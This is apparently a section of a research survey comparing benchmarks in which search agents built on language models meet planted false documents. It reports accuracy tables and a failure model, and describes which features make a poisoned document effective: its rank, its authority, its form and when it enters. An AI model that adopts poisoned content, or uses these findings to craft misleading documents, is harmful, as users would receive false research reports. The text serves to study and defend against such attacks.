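In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets with thousands of linked articles about invented events. They wrote 587 questions and had each model answer every question ten times, using tools to search for and open articles. In the adversarial condition, the first search returned one extra article at the top of the results, with false but plausible details that contradicted the right answer. All the truthful articles remained available, and the agents had practically no limit on searches.

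| Model | Accuracy, normal search | Accuracy, one false article on top | Tool calls, normal | Tool calls, with false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

GPT-5 made nearly the same number of tool calls with the false article as without it. GPT-4o averaged just over one call per question, so it must rarely have opened an article after searching, and it probably answered from the titles and snippets. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, hardly used the tools and scored close to zero with or without the false article. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% with normal search and 93% with the false article.

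Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely too heavily on whichever article ranks first. Their experiment can't test this because the false article always ranked first. That article was also written to match the question, and an article that answers a question directly might mislead a model at any rank.

*DRNoise* (2026) more clearly separates finding evidence from using it. Its 100 tasks concern invented business records. In one, the agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificate entries and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The false version of the collection adds a short review from a trade publication that names a different supplier.

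| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The last column counts only tasks that the agent had solved, so it resembles an adoption rate on known items. But the agent had solved them by searching, so nothing in its memory contradicted the false review.

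GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every task, with or without the false document. With the false document present, it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Partial records were often enough to solve a task, since without the false document the agent solved about 80 tasks but found a complete set in only 45. The drop in complete sets therefore can't fully explain the false document's effect.

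*DRNoise* gives a simple way to think about the two possible failures. Let $r$ be the chance that the agent finds evidence ruling out the false answer before it stops, $\delta_0$ the chance that it gives the false answer if it hasn't found any, and $\delta_1$ the chance that it does so even after finding some. The chance of a false answer is then

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

When the researchers put all the records and the false review in the prompt, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on only 8 of the 100 tasks. When it searched instead, it gave the false answer on 84% of the tasks it had solved, in the run used for these comparisons. If the agent gave the false answer 8% of the time after finding a refutation ($\delta_1 = 0.08$) and every time it didn't find one ($\delta_0 = 1$), it would have found a refutation in only about 17% of cases. If it ignored half of the refutations it found,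 it would have found one in about 32% of cases. The second assumption may be closer, because in two of the three search records the researchers examined in detail, the agent gave the false answer after a refutation had appeared.

Prompts can fix much of this failure. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document from 12% to 28%. Telling it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised accuracy to 64–67%, but those instructions describe the trap fairly exactly, so this result doesn't show how well an ordinary warning would work. Replacing one of the two sets of records with a document that directly stated the true answer also raised accuracy, to 63%.

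*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined full research reports instead of short answers. The researchers took 100 tasks from an existing benchmark of research agents and used their framework, MisKnow-Agent, to produce 5,933 documents supporting false conclusions. They tested two open agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

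None of the open systems' reports reached the planted conclusions without false documents, but 54.7% did with one. More documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. For Gemini Deep Research, the rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. However, the researchers gave Gemini the documents through its local-file interface, and it may treat a user's files differently from pages it finds itself.

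Before the tests, five models with search tools checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading. The five included all three models that later ran the open systems, so a model could reject a document when asked to check it and still accept the same document while writing a report.

Timing had a large effect. In the open systems, 40.5% of reports adopted the conclusion when the false material entered before the research began, and 85.5% did when it entered just before the final write-up. Research done after the false material enters thus seems to remove some of it, but the agents rarely reject it while writing. Rank in the search results hardly mattered. The adoption rate was 66.2% with false documents at the front of the list and 64.5% with them at the back. The small effect of rank is some evidence against Shah and Ozgur's explanation, although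 the systems and tasks differ.

Extra checking helped some models more than others. Zhu and colleagues tried a prompt that asked DeerFlow to verify evidence, a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, and both together. Without these measures, the adoption rate was 60–76%, depending on the model. With both, it fell as low as 15% for one model but was still 62% for Intern-S1-Pro, higher than with either measure alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the same false documents and treat them as confirmation.

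### How much an official source adds

Three of the benchmarks varied the apparent source of the same kind of false claim:

| Test and measure | Low-status source | Ordinary source or none | Official or high-status source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedMisBench*: correct answers lost | Patient's claim: 18.5% | Plain statement: 65.2% | Guideline or hospital document: 69.5% |
| *DRNoise*: solved tasks switched to the false answer | Anonymous forum post: 54.3% | Trade publication: 84.0% | Audit report: 82.7% |
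| Zhu and colleagues: reports adopting the false conclusion, open systems | Low authority: 46.2% | Medium authority: 57.7% | High authority: 61.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues: the same, Gemini Deep Research | Low authority: 8% | Medium authority: 46% | High authority: 54% |

Models discount a source that looks unreliable, sometimes heavily, but give an official source little more weight than an ordinary one. A page that looks like a routine trade article would therefore mislead a model nearly as well as a forged audit. The forum post in *DRNoise* also hedged its claim, which may explain part of its weaker effect. In the open systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, a document's form had a somewhat larger effect than its authority. The systems adopted conclusions from documents written like research papers in 61.0% of reports, and from documents written like social media posts in 37.5%.

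### Failing to search and overriding known facts

In ClashEval's target cell, a model that adopts the planted answer gives up a correct answer it already knew. In the agent benchmarks, the right answer is in documents that the agent could find. Shah and Ozgur removed every question that a strong model could answer without tools, and the suppliers in *DRNoise* don't exist, so the agents had no correct prior answer. Zhu and colleagues did not test what the models would answer without documents. One document from their pilot work forecast that trusts would become the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry, which a model could not have stored as a fact.

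A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Knowing more facts would help it answer ClashEval's questions but not questions about invented suppliers. An agent that always looked for a second source could do well on *DRNoise* but might still abandon a fact it knew when given only one passage.

The same instruction can also have opposite effects in different benchmarks. In *FutureBench*, the Verify prompt raised adoption on older events, where the models had no other document to compare with the passage. In *DRNoise*, a request to verify lowered adoption because the models could consult other records. Telling a model to trust its own knowledge helped in *FutureBench* but would be pointless in *DRNoise*.

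Few experiments combine the two problems. The web-search test by Yang and colleagues did so by altering search results for questions that models could answer without a tool. *MedMisBench* instead added a search tool to questions that already contained a false claim. On a set of especially hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its correct answers without search and 16.1% with it. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search.
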